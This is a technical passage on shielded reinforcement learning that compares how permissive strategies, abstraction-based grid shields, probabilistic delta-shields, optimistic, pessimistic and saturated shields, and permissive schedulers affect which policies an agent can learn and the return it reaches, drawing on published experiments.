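Wen and colleagues combined a permissive strategy with learning two years before Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning. Their program computes the strategy, adds the strategy's memory to the game state, and deletes every move the strategy does not allow. This is the same construction as the shielded MDP. The program then runs maximin-Q learning, a version of Q-learning for games. The maximin-Q update takes the maximum over the agent's moves and the minimum over the opponent's.

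The method was tested on a robot that must not collide with another robot in a square grid. The learner, which did not know the reward in advance, received 1 point whenever its robot stood diagonally next to the other, with discount factor γ = 0.9. In the 4 by 4 grid, a robot that needs at least k steps to reach a diagonal position can earn at most 0.9ᵏ/(1 − 0.9). The learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which match this bound for k = 0 to 3. "Never collide" is a safety rule, so the maximally permissive strategy exists and the learner found a true optimum.

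They then added the rule that the robot must visit one of two corners infinitely often. This rule has no maximally permissive strategy. In a 3 by 3 grid, they compared a memoryless permissive strategy with six others that counted the moves since the last visit to a corner and kept this count below a maximum N. A larger N gives a more permissive strategy.

| Strategy | Best learned return | Learning time in seconds |
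|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 5.7368 | 9.87 |
| N = 4 | 8.0922 | 9.70 |
| N = 6 | 8.8658 | 16.00 |
| N = 8 | 9.2442 | 27.34 |
| N = 10 | 9.4647 | 41.54 |
| N = 14 | 9.7034 | 83.88 |
| N = 20 | 9.8616 | 275.88 |

The returns follow a simple formula that the paper does not mention. To four decimals, all six values with a counter equal

10 − 0.9ᴺ / (1 − 0.9ᴺ).

This is the return of a robot that earns 1 point on every move except one in every N. The memoryless value fits the same formula with N = 2, as if the robot missed the point on every second move. The robot apparently loses one point each time it visits a corner, and a larger N lets it delay the visit longer. As N grows, the return approaches 10 but never reaches it. By the formula, N = 44 would come within 0.01 of 10, but it would require a larger table and much longer training.

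With discounting, a shield that gives the agent a long enough deadline for reaching the goal can, in general, bring the return arbitrarily close to its upper limit. That limit is the optimal return under the safety rule "never make the goal unreachable". The agent can follow the best policy for this rule for N steps and then head for the goal. Its return then differs from the optimum by at most γᴺ times the largest possible difference between two returns.

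A permissive strategy without such a deadline gives no guarantee of this kind. In another test, on the 4 by 4 grid, the robot had to visit two corners infinitely often, provided the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. Wen and colleagues expected almost the same return as without this rule, since the robot could follow its old strategy for any finite number of moves. The learned return was lower because the permissive strategy their software computed left out some winning strategies.

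## How do conservative abstractions remove good policies?

A shield built from an exact model removes no safe policy, but engineers rarely have an exact model. Their abstractions usually allow some behaviour that the real environment never shows, and the shield can block a safe action to guard against it. Q-learning then converges to the best policy that the shield still allows.

### What minimal interference means

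The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is minimally interfering only relative to its abstraction. It blocks no more actions than it must to enforce the rule in every environment that fits the abstraction. A shield designed only for the agent's real environment could block fewer.

To prove this, they take an arbitrary blocked action and construct an environment in which the agent could not safely take it. Each state of this environment pairs a state of the abstraction with an observation. After each action, the environment draws the next pair uniformly at random from all pairs that the abstraction allows. Every finite sequence of events that fits the abstraction therefore has positive probability.

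The abstraction is thus exact for this environment, so the earlier argument for exact models applies. A blocked action can take the agent out of the winning region, and from there it reaches an error with positive probability, whatever it does. A shield that must work in this environment therefore has to block the action.

A single environment can be constructed in which every blocked action can lead to an error. In the agent's real environment, however, some of the moves that lead to the error may never happen, so the blocked action may be safe.

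### The water tank

In the water tank example, the shield lets the valve open only when the tank holds at most 93 litres, because it allows for three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow.

Now suppose that the tank feeds a heating circuit that always draws at least 0.5 litres per second. The level then rises by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds. A tank at 94 litres reaches at most 98.5 and one at 95 reaches at most 99.5, so opening would be safe at both levels. The shield still blocks it, because its abstraction includes an outflow of zero. An engineer who is sure of the circuit can raise the lower bound on the outflow to 0.5 and compute a new shield. (The automaton that Alshiekh and colleagues use registers any level over 99 as an overflow, so with their labels only 94 would become available.)

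The shield blocks opening the valve at high levels, but it lets a valve that has already been open for three seconds stay open as long as it can still close in time, so the tank can fill almost to the top. The level then has to fall to 93 before the next refill, although 95 would be low enough. This reduces the return only if the heater runs most efficiently with a nearly full tank. In the experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, Q-learning found an optimal policy both with and without the shield, so the blocked actions did not reduce the return.

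### A finer abstraction never blocks more

Call one abstraction finer than another if there is a map h from the states of its game to the states of the coarser game with two properties:

1. If the fine game can move from x to y under action a, the coarse game can move from h(x) to h(y) under a.
2. If x is an error state, so is h(x).

The fine shield then permits in x every action that the coarse shield permits in h(x). To prove this, let V be the winning region of the coarse game and U the set of fine states x with h(x) in V. By the second property, U contains no error states. Take any x in U and any action a that the coarse shield permits in h(x). If the fine game can move from x to y under a, the coarse game can move from h(x) to h(y), so h(y) is in V and y is in U. The agent can therefore stay in U forever.

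The computation of the fine winning region removes a state only when every action there can lead to an error or to a state removed earlier. No state of U can be the first in U to be removed, because each has at least one action whose outcomes all lie in U. So U lies inside the fine winning region, and the fine shield permits a.

Every policy that the coarse shield permits therefore remains available under the fine one, so refining a valid abstraction cannot lower the shielded optimum. The shielded optimum can rise no higher than the safe optimum.

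The invented example with s0 and s1 shows both cases. Each row of the table adds one imaginary fall to the abstraction in the row above.

| Actions that can end in a fall | Permitted in s1 | Permitted in s0 | Shielded optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge | path, detour | stop, go | 7.2 |
| edge, path | detour | stop, go | 6 |
| edge, path, detour | none | stop | 6 |
| edge, path, detour, stop | none | none | no shield exists |

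Without the path, the agent stops in s0, because "go" is then worth only 4.5 and stopping is worth 6. If s1 had another safe action worth 7, the agent would still go, because 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 is more than 6. The choice in s0 changes when the best remaining value in s1 falls below 6/0.9, about 6.67.

This kind of loss is hard to notice in operation, because counting the shield's interventions may not reveal it. Under the second row's shield, an agent that follows its Q-table stops in s0 and never reaches s1, so the shield never intervenes, even though the abstraction lowers the return by a sixth of the safe optimum.

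### Merged states and an adversarial environment

Much of the extra behaviour comes from merging states. If the engineer leaves out a feature that matters for safety, a valid abstraction has to include everything that could happen under any value of that feature. For example, if the path in s1 is icy only in winter, an abstraction without the season must include a possible fall all year, so the shield blocks the path in summer too. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield computed on merged states remains sound for the original system, so this merging can make the shield more restrictive but not unsafe.

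Another source is the treatment of chance as an opponent, which Könighofer and colleagues warn may be overly conservative.

But under a rule that tolerates no risk, the opponent alone removes no safe policy, because even an unlikely collision is a violation. It does remove safe policies when it can combine moves that never occur together. In their drone example, if the real wind keeps its direction for several minutes but the game does not record that direction, the opponent can push the drone east at one step and west at the next.

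### Grids over continuous spaces

A water level or a speed can take infinitely many values, so a game cannot list them all. The usual method divides the state space into a grid and treats each cell as one state. Under a given action, one cell can reach another if some point in the first can reach some point in the second. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a shield that is safe for the cells is also safe for the original system.

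The rounding adds up from step to step because the opponent may pick a new point in the current cell every time. Suppose the tank's level is divided into cells of 5 litres, and the valve opens at 85. A level of 89 could rise to 91, which is in the next cell. In that cell, 94 could rise to 96, and in the one after it, 99 could rise to 101. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at 85, although the real tank would hold at most 91 litres after three seconds.

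The same calculation for other cell widths gives these limits:

| Cell width in litres | Cells | Valve may open | Valve may close |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grid | – | below 94 | above 3 |
| 1 | 100 | below 94 | from 4 |
| 2 | 50 | below 94 | from 8 |
| 5 | 20 | below 85 | from 20 |
| 10 | 10 | below 70 | from 40 |
| 20 | 5 | below 40 | from 80 |
| 25 | 4 | no shield exists | no shield exists |

The return can fall less steadily than the limits tighten. If the heater is cheapest to run at about 60 litres, the agent can keep the level near 60 with 10-litre cells but not with 20-litre cells, which let it open the valve only below 40 litres and close it only at 80 or above.

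Smaller cells do not always make the shield more permissive. With cells of 1.5 litres, an inflow of 2 litres can raise the level by two cells, and the shield permits opening only below 90 litres, compared with 94 for cells of 2 litres. However, it permits closing from 6 litres instead of 8, so neither shield is more permissive than the other. The ordering proof does not apply because the boundaries of the 2-litre cells cut through some of the smaller cells, which rules out a map h. The proof does apply when the engineer splits existing cells, for instance by halving them.

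The shape of the cells also matters. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, with a disc-shaped obstacle at the origin. Any point that starts outside the disc stays safe forever, but on a grid of squares with side 1, the computation marks every cell as unsafe. Each square contains points at different distances from the centre, so the opponent can move the point inwards a little at every step until it hits the disc. If the grid uses angle and radius instead, each cell covers a narrow range of radii that the motion never leaves, so only the cells that overlap the disc are unsafe.

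### What the grid experiments measured

In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues computed grid shields for five simulated systems, including a ball that a player must keep bouncing, a car that follows another car, and an oil pump. The agents learned with the tool UPPAAL Stratego, which rates actions by Q-values. Coarse grids often gave no usable shield. For the car, the computation marked the starting state as unsafe with about 190,000 cells, but a grid of 1.5 million cells worked. For the oil pump, 280,000 cells were too few and 1.1 million were enough. The paper does not report returns for different grid sizes.

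It does compare the two positions of the shield on the same grid. In the car example, agents that trained under the shield averaged a cost of 6,912. Agents that received it only after training averaged 11,371 when the shield chose substitute actions at random, and 10,768 when the researchers optimised the choice for cost. The permitted actions are the same in all three cases, so training without the shield can explain the gap, but the abstraction cannot.

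The 2024 paper gives the most direct evidence on return. Brorholt and colleagues built one shield on a grid in the ordinary coordinates and another on a grid in coordinates that suit the motion, such as angle and radius for a satellite. All agents in this table learned in the ordinary coordinates.

| System and measure | No shield | Ordinary grid | Adapted grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, return (higher is better) | 1.123 | 0.786 (176,400 cells) | 1.499 (27,300 cells) |
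| Bouncing ball, cost (lower is better) | 39.897 | 37.607 (520,000 cells) | 36.593 (650 cells) |
| Pole on a cart, cost (lower is better) | 0.007 | 0.019 (900 cells) | 0.001 (400 cells) |

The satellite has to visit targets that appear at random places while avoiding obstacles. The ordinary grid marks a wide area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although the satellite could circle there safely. Any target in that area is therefore out of reach, which probably explains why the return is only about half that on the adapted grid.

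The figures are learned returns rather than optimal ones. The unshielded satellite earned less than the one with the adapted shield, which could not happen if both had learned optimal policies. The paper does not report the spread between training runs, and the differences for the ball and the cart are small. Its two grids differ in shape as well as size, and neither shield is strictly more permissive than the other. The satellite result is still good evidence that a poor abstraction can greatly reduce return, but it does not isolate the effect of cell width.

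*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the method. For the bouncing ball, they report that a grid coarser than their 1.43 million cells gives a less permissive shield, or one that permits nothing, but again they give no returns for the coarser grids. They also found that if the engineer declares everything outside the grid unsafe, the shield forbids the player to hit a fast ball, because very high speeds lie outside the grid.

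### What refinement costs

Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells along each variable, so with k variables it multiplies the total by 2ᵏ. The time to solve the game grows in proportion to the number of cells, but solving it first requires working out which cells can reach which. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues did this by simulating from sample points in each cell. With 4 points per side, computing the ball's shield took 2 minutes and 14 seconds for 900,000 cells and 19 minutes for 3.6 million.

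A method that computes guaranteed bounds on the motion took 41 hours on the larger grid. With a coarser time step it still took more than 24 hours and classified the starting state as unsafe. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already criticised finite abstractions of continuous systems as typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse.

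Better coordinates can avoid much of this computation. The ball's total energy stays constant while it flies, so Brorholt and colleagues replaced its height with its energy and needed 650 cells and 1.3 seconds, instead of 19 minutes with the ordinary grid. But a grid over energy and height, without velocity, marked every cell as unsafe because it doesn't distinguish a rising ball from a falling one.

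They knew of no such constant for the pole on the cart, so they solved the game on a coarse grid for only three rounds, fitted a curve to the boundary of the unsafe region, and measured the pole's speed relative to that curve. A 20 by 20 grid in the new coordinates then gave a usable shield, while a grid with the same number of cells in the original coordinates did not.

If the equations of motion are unknown, the engineer has to build the abstraction from data. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) claims to prove that this approach can identify the maximal set of safe policies in finite time.

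### When the abstraction leaves something out

An abstraction can also exclude behaviour that really occurs. The shield then permits unsafe actions, and the agent loses safety instead of return. For example, if the engineer assumes an outflow of at least 0.5 litres and someone turns off the heating circuit, opening the valve at 95 litres can bring the level to 101.

The simulation method has this weakness because a finite number of sample points can miss a transition. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with an agent that acted at random for a million episodes. On the ball's 900,000-cell grid, a shield computed from 2 points per side let the ball stop bouncing, while shields computed from 4 or more points had no observed violations.

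On a coarse grid for a voltage converter, 2 points per side gave a shield that passed the test, but with 3 or 4 points the computation marked the starting state as unsafe. The transitions missed with 2 points had offset some of the grid's excessive caution. The resulting shield was useful, but the test is the only evidence that it is safe.

Leaving out a variable can have the same effect. Brorholt and colleagues' tool sets every omitted variable to its initial value, and they warn that the shield may be unsound if an omitted variable affects what happens next.

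Leaving a possible behaviour out of the abstraction can raise the return. If the abstraction in the invented example omits the fall from the edge, the shield permits the edge. Q-learning then converges to a return of 8.1, above the safe optimum of 7.2, but the agent falls in one run in ten. A higher return after a refinement is therefore no evidence that the new abstraction is better. The engineer has to check separately that any behaviour the new abstraction excludes cannot happen.

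## How do probabilistic thresholds change the set of permitted policies?

A zero-risk shield is useful only if the agent can avoid every chance of a violation, and often it cannot. A drone in gusty wind or a car in traffic always has some chance of hitting something. The winning region is then small or empty, and the shield blocks almost everything. An engineer can instead set a risk threshold, the maximum probability with which a policy may violate the rule. This makes more policies acceptable, but a shield can no longer permit all of them while enforcing the threshold.

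In a risky version of the invented example, every action in s1 can end in a fall, with probability 0.005 for the detour, 0.01 for the path and 0.1 for the edge. The path and detour rewards for arriving safely are slightly higher than before, so the average rewards stay at 5, 8 and 9. Stopping in s0 still has no risk. An exact zero-risk shield now blocks "go", so the agent stops and earns 6. Under a threshold of 0.01, the agent may go and take the path, which earns 7.2.

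### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the game against an adversarial environment with an MDP whose probabilities the engineer knows or has estimated. For each action they compute its least risk, the smallest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Their δ-shield, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, permits an action a in a state s if

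δ · (least risk of a) ≤ least risk of the safest action in s.

With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits all of them. With δ = 0.5, it permits actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one.

In s1, the safest action is the detour, with a risk of 0.005. The shield permits the path once δ drops to 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the edge once δ drops to 0.05, because 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. In s0, stopping has a risk of 0, so the right-hand side of the rule is 0, and "go" would be permitted only if 0.005δ ≤ 0. The shield therefore blocks "go" at every positive δ. In general, wherever a riskless action exists, the δ-shield permits only riskless actions for any positive δ.

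The last column of the table shows what would happen if stopping also had a risk of 0.005 and still paid 6 on average.

| δ | Permitted in s1 | Best return, stopping riskless | Best return, stopping risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | detour | 6 | 6 |
| above 0.05, up to 0.5 | path, detour | 6 | 7.2 |
| above 0, up to 0.05 | edge, path, detour | 6 | 8.1 |
| 0 | edge, path, detour | 8.1 | 8.1 |

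Adding a tiny risk to stopping thus raises the best return from 6 to as much as 8.1. Comparing differences in risk avoids this jump. Heck and colleagues also test an additive δ-shield, which permits an action if its risk exceeds the smallest one by no more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.005, this shield permits "go" and the path but not the edge, and the agent earns 7.2.

Both δ-shields suit Q-learning well. Their permitted actions depend only on the current state, so the learner doesn't need to track a shield state. The safest action also always remains available. If δ stays fixed, Q-learning converges to the best return achievable with the permitted actions. Jansen and colleagues also propose lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and resetting it once progress resumes. The shield then changes during learning, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

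### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the computer game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes and computed the risks in an MDP that leaves out the dots, since dots do not affect safety. Leaving out the dots reduced the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The computation looked only ten steps ahead, partly because the probability of eventually being caught is often 1.

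The agent gained 10 points per dot and 500 for finishing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. It used approximate Q-learning with a few features, such as the distance to the closest dot. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without | Wins with | Computing the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
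| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% | 584 s |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% | 1,072 s |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% | 3,681 s |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% | 19,941 s |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead did not stop them from encircling the player. In a second test, a forklift had to fetch packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. Without a shield, it averaged −186 points and completed 16% of its runs. Shielding its decisions at the two crossings closest to the exit raised these figures to −27.6 points and 31%. Shielding eight crossings raised them to 420 points and 71%.

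These gains are large, but they were measured during training. An unshielded learner that is caught in nearly every episode loses 500 points each time, which explains much of the gap. The paper does not compare different values of δ, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much a stricter threshold reduces return.

### Permitted risks add up

The least risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still lead to a violation with high probability.

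In a small example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states in a row. In each of the first two it can "rush", which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state, or "wait", which always leads to the next state. In the third state it has no choice, and a bad state follows with probability 0.1. The threshold is 0.2.

An agent that waits in both states has a risk of 0.1. Rushing in one of them raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is acceptable, but rushing in both raises it to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is not. In each state, the least possible risk is 0.19 if the agent rushes and 0.1 if it waits, so the δ-shield permits rushing in both states when δ is at most 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53 and in neither when δ is larger. No value of δ therefore permits exactly the acceptable policies. With twenty such choices in a row instead of two, the shield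 with δ = 0.5 permits an agent to rush every time, and that agent reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.89.

The rule can also be too strict. Under a threshold of 0.1, every policy in the risky version of the invented example is acceptable, since even the edge has a risk of only 0.1. The δ-shield still blocks "go" at every positive δ, which lowers the agent's return from 8.1 to 6.

An absolute limit on each action's risk has the same weakness. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets such a limit, but it is memoryless to keep the computation manageable, so it doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken. The agent can therefore take the maximum permitted risk repeatedly.

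Jansen and colleagues consider a more cautious rule, which rates each action by its risk if the agent then behaves as dangerously as possible. A limit on this worst-case risk does hold globally, but it can rule out every action. With a threshold of 0.15 in the three-state example, both first actions would fail because the agent might rush later, even though an agent that waits twice has a risk of only 0.1.

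### Why no shield can have both properties

A shield with memory could solve the three-state example by permitting the second rush only if the agent waited first. But memory is not enough in general, because strong safety and strong permissiveness can conflict at any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, as Heck and colleagues showed.

The proof lets the shield use the whole history, including the probabilities with which the agent made its earlier choices, but the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

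The MDP for the threshold 0.5 starts with a step that leads to a left or a right state with probability 0.5 each. In both states the agent can "hold", which ends the run harmlessly, or "grab", which ends it in a bad state. Three policies matter:

- *Left* grabs in the left state and holds in the right one. Its risk is 0.5.
- *Right* holds in the left state and grabs in the right one. Its risk is also 0.5.
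- *Both* grabs in either state. Its risk is 1.

Suppose a shield is both strongly safe and strongly permissive. *Left* meets the threshold, so by strong permissiveness the shield lets it grab in the left state. The shield's decision depends only on the history and the proposed action. These are the same when an agent following *Both* reaches the left state, so the shield lets this agent grab too. By the same argument with *Right*, the shield also lets it grab in the right state. *Both* therefore passes unchanged and reaches a bad state with probability 1, which contradicts strong safety.

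For any other threshold t strictly between 0 and 1, let x be half the smaller of t and 1 − t. The first step now leads left with probability x, right with probability x, directly to a bad state with probability t − x, and otherwise to a harmless end. A policy that grabs on one side has a risk of exactly t, and one that grabs on both sides has a risk of t + x. The rest of the argument is the same. The argument fails at t = 0 because *Left* and *Right* are then unacceptable, so the shield can block "grab" on both sides.

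### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

No shield can have both properties, so Heck and colleagues construct one shield for each. Both shields keep a running total along the agent's path. Once a choice fails a shield's test, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions in that state.

The *optimistic shield* adds up the extra risk the agent has taken. For each choice, it multiplies the increase in the lowest achievable violation probability by the probability of reaching that point. It permits the next choice if the total, including that choice, is at most the threshold minus the lowest achievable violation probability from the start. In the three-state example this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A first rush uses 0.09 of it. A second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it.

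The optimistic shield is strongly permissive because the total along a single path never exceeds the extra risk of the whole policy, so a policy that meets the threshold never exceeds the allowance. But the total leaves out the risk taken on other paths. In the two-branch MDP, grabbing on either the left or the right adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the allowance, so the shield permits both.

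Random choices also create other paths, so a policy can exceed the threshold without the shield intervening. Suppose the agent in the three-state example tosses a fair coin to decide whether to rush in the first state, then always rushes in the second. The total is 0.0855 if it rushed first and 0.09 if it waited, so the shield never intervenes. But the policy's risk is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, which is above the threshold.

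The *pessimistic shield* starts from the worst policy and adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced the risk. It permits a choice once the total reaches the worst possible risk minus the threshold, which is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 in the three-state example. Rushing in the first state adds nothing to the total, so the shield blocks it. Waiting there reduces the worst possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19, which adds 0.081 and lets the agent rush in the second state. This shield is strongly safe because, when it permits a risky choice, every policy that has made the same choices so far meets the threshold.

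Under the optimistic shield, Q-learning can reach the safe optimum, but it may instead converge to an unacceptable policy that earns more. Under the pessimistic shield, it never converges to an unacceptable policy, but it may miss all the good ones. In the risky version of the invented example, with a threshold of 0.01, the optimistic shield permits "go" and the path, which gives the safe optimum of 7.2. The pessimistic shield blocks "go" because the agent might take the edge, so the agent earns 6.

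Both shields also enlarge the learner's table by adding a shield state, which consists of the running total and the probability of the path so far. In an environment with loops, these can take infinitely many values, in which case the convergence theorem for finite tables does not apply.

### Saturated shields

A strongly safe shield is *saturated* if allowing any more policies would make it no longer strongly safe. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield. For MDPs with loops, their proof uses the axiom of choice, so it doesn't show how to find one.

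The two-branch MDP has many saturated shields. For any p between 0 and 1, one of them lets the agent grab with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. They all use the full threshold of 0.5, and none is more permissive than another, but their returns can differ greatly. Suppose grabbing gives a reward of 10 on the left and 4 on the right, holding gives 0, and γ = 0.9 as before.

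| Shield | Where the agent may grab | Risk of the best permitted policy | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk, pessimistic, or δ-shield with δ > 0 | nowhere | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated, p = 0 | right | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Saturated, p = 0.5 | either side, half of the time | 0.5 | 3.15 |
| Saturated, p = 1 | left | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Optimistic | both sides | 1 | 6.3 |

The safe optimum is 4.5, so only the shield with p = 1 preserves it. A designer who does not know the rewards has no reason to prefer that shield.

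The row for p = 0.5 assumes that the agent can choose at random. Ordinary Q-learning has one entry per action and ends up always choosing the best action. This shield blocks grabbing with probability 1 on either side, so such an agent can only hold, and earns 0. To reach 3.15, the learner needs an extra entry for the mixture "grab half of the time". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses mixtures, since its shield restricts the learner to a set of randomised policies that meet the threshold.

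### Building a shield from logged behaviour

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step, using a log of an agent's proposed choices. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions. For each logged choice, they tentatively permit it and the choices that led to it, then compute the highest risk of any policy now permitted. They keep the choice if this risk is within the threshold and discard it otherwise. Every intermediate shield is strongly safe, and its decisions on the logged choices agree with those of some saturated shield.

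The order of the log affects which policies the shield permits. In the two-branch MDP, if "grab" on the left appears first, the shield permits it and later rejects "grab" on the right. If "grab" on the right appears first, the agent's return is limited to 1.8 instead of 4.5. The designer can filter the log so that unhelpful choices don't use up the threshold.

The same method can run while the agent acts, with an update after every episode. The shield then blocks a new choice when the agent first proposes it and, if the choice passes the test, permits it from the next episode on. Updating at every step would let the agent use the new choice immediately, but it breaks the safety guarantee. Suppose the agent follows *Both*. Whichever side it lands on, the shield starts from the same initial version, checks "grab" on that side only, finds a risk of 0.5, and permits it. The agent therefore always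 reaches a bad state. Each updated shield is strongly safe, but the shield the agent gets depends on where it lands, so no single shield covers both outcomes. Updating between episodes avoids this because the side on which "grab" is permitted is fixed before the next run starts.

Once the shield stops changing, Q-learning converges to the best return that the final shield permits. Here, the final shield depends on what the agent happened to propose early on. If an inexperienced learner in the two-branch MDP is equally likely to propose its first grab on either side, it ends up with the worse shield half the time. Because the shield only adds permissions, the agent cannot switch to the better shield after learning the rewards.

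### How much the shields permit

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated environments. The table shows results for three of them, using a threshold of 0.2 and agents that optimise reward and ignore safety. Each cell gives the share of the agent's choices that the shield permits, followed by the shielded agent's risk.

| Shield | Corridor with pit | Small drone task | Large drone task |
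|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100% (0.125) | 100% (0.240) | 100% (0.912) |
| Zero-risk | 2.0% (0) | 20.7% (0) | 16.0% (0) |
| Pessimistic | 2.0% (0) | 20.7% (0) | 16.0% (0) |
| Additive δ-shield | 73.5% (0.125) | about 100% (0.240) | 91.5% (0.139) |
| Optimistic | about 100% (0.125) | about 100% (0.242) | 96.7% (0.586) |
| Built from a log | 96.8% (0.125) | 65.6% (0.200) | 74.3% (0.200) |
| Updated between episodes | 93.6% (0.125) | 53.8% (0.160) | 73.3% (0.197) |

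The pessimistic shield permitted almost nothing that the zero-risk shield blocked. The additive δ-shield did well on the large drone task, but on the small one it blocked almost nothing and let the agent exceed the threshold. The original δ-shield behaved identically to the zero-risk shield in all tests, because each environment has a policy without risk. The log-based shields were the most permissive of those that guarantee the threshold, and in both drone tasks the agent's risk reached the threshold under them.

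These shields need data. The log used here had one million steps, although the share of permitted choices was usually close to its final value after 40,000. The shields also depend on the agent repeating the same histories. For an agent that acted at random in the small drone task, the log-based shield permitted 72.2% of choices, no more than the zero-risk shield, probably because random behaviour rarely produces the same history twice.

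Heck and colleagues therefore also built shields without memory, which always make the same decision in a given state, whatever the history. This raised the share to 81.2% for the random agent but lowered it from 65.6% to 23.9% for the reward-optimising agent in the same task. The paper reports no returns, and a shield that permits 74% of an agent's choices may still block the few that matter most for return.

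### Permissive schedulers

A shield without memory that permits a fixed set of actions in each state is much the same as a *permissive scheduler*. Researchers in formal verification, who call a policy a "scheduler", studied permissive schedulers before the term "shield" reached reinforcement learning. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) calls a permissive scheduler safe if every policy that chooses only from the actions it permits meets the threshold.

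Merging all acceptable policies can permit an unacceptable one. In one example, the agent chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another, and the risk threshold is 0.3. Only the combination of a and c is unacceptable, with a risk of 0.36. The other three combinations together use all four actions, so a scheduler that permits all of them also permits a with c. A safe scheduler must therefore exclude a or c.

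An exact description of the acceptable policies would list all minimal combinations of actions that break the threshold, and this list can be very long. Junges and colleagues describe a chain of n states where the agent moves on with probability 0.5 or 1, depending on its action. The threshold forbids choosing the probability-1 action in any n/2 of the states, which gives 184,756 minimal forbidden combinations for n = 20.

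Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, instead look for a single scheduler that blocks as little as possible. The engineer assigns a penalty to blocking each action, and the program minimises the total penalty while guaranteeing the required property. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Their solver improves its scheduler as it runs, so the engineer can stop it early. However, the penalties reflect what the engineer thinks is important. In the two-branch MDP, equal penalties for the two grabs would make the schedulers worth 1.8 and 4.5 look equally good.

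Junges and colleagues use learning to find out which scheduler is best. They know the transition probabilities but not the costs of actions, which the agent tries to minimise. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It computes a safe permissive scheduler with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions.
2. Q-learning finds the cheapest policy within that scheduler and records the costs it encounters.
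3. From these costs, the program computes a lower bound on the cost of any policy, whether acceptable or not.
4. If the best policy so far matches this bound or is cheap enough for the engineer, the search ends. Otherwise the program excludes the policies already covered and starts again.

Junges and colleagues prove that this search eventually finds the optimum, because in the worst case it goes through every acceptable policy. In the two-branch MDP, it would find the return of 4.5 even if the first scheduler permitted only the right-hand grab, but it could not stop early because the bound does not depend on safety and would stay at 6.3. Their implementation considers only policies that do not randomise, and they note that a randomised policy may perform better.

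The experiments tested the method on a robot that avoids a randomly moving janitor, a machine that must stay close to a line, and an explorer that must stay in contact with its operator. Lower costs are better, and the times cover only the computation of the schedulers.

| Task | States | Lowest safe cost | Cost after round 1 | Cost after the last reported round | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
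| Janitor | 625 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 (round 2) | 2,578 s |
| Line | 455 | 716.0 | 717.1 | 716.5 (round 13) | 306 s |
| Explorer, small | 823 | 54.5 | 113.3 | 57.3 (round 3) | 105 s |
| Explorer, large | 1,495 | 72.9 | 163.1 | 78.2 (round 7) | 1,319 s |

In the explorer tasks, every policy that the first scheduler allowed had more than twice the lowest safe cost. Q-learning cannot reduce this cost until the program supplies another scheduler. In the janitor task, the first scheduler already allowed an optimal policy, but the program could not confirm that it was optimal because the lower bound stayed at 84.

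Junges and colleagues also found that schedulers which permit many actions often let the agent reach only a few states. Permitting every action in a state the agent never reaches adds no risk, so the solver can increase the number of permitted actions by blocking the way to a large part of the environment.

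## Can a probabilistic shield keep the best safe policy?

A probabilistic shield can preserve the best policy that meets a risk threshold if the agent commits in advance to how it will divide its remaining risk among the states it may reach next. Shields that only block or permit single actions cannot guarantee this, because the best policy may have to choose between actions at random.

### Why blocking actions is not enough

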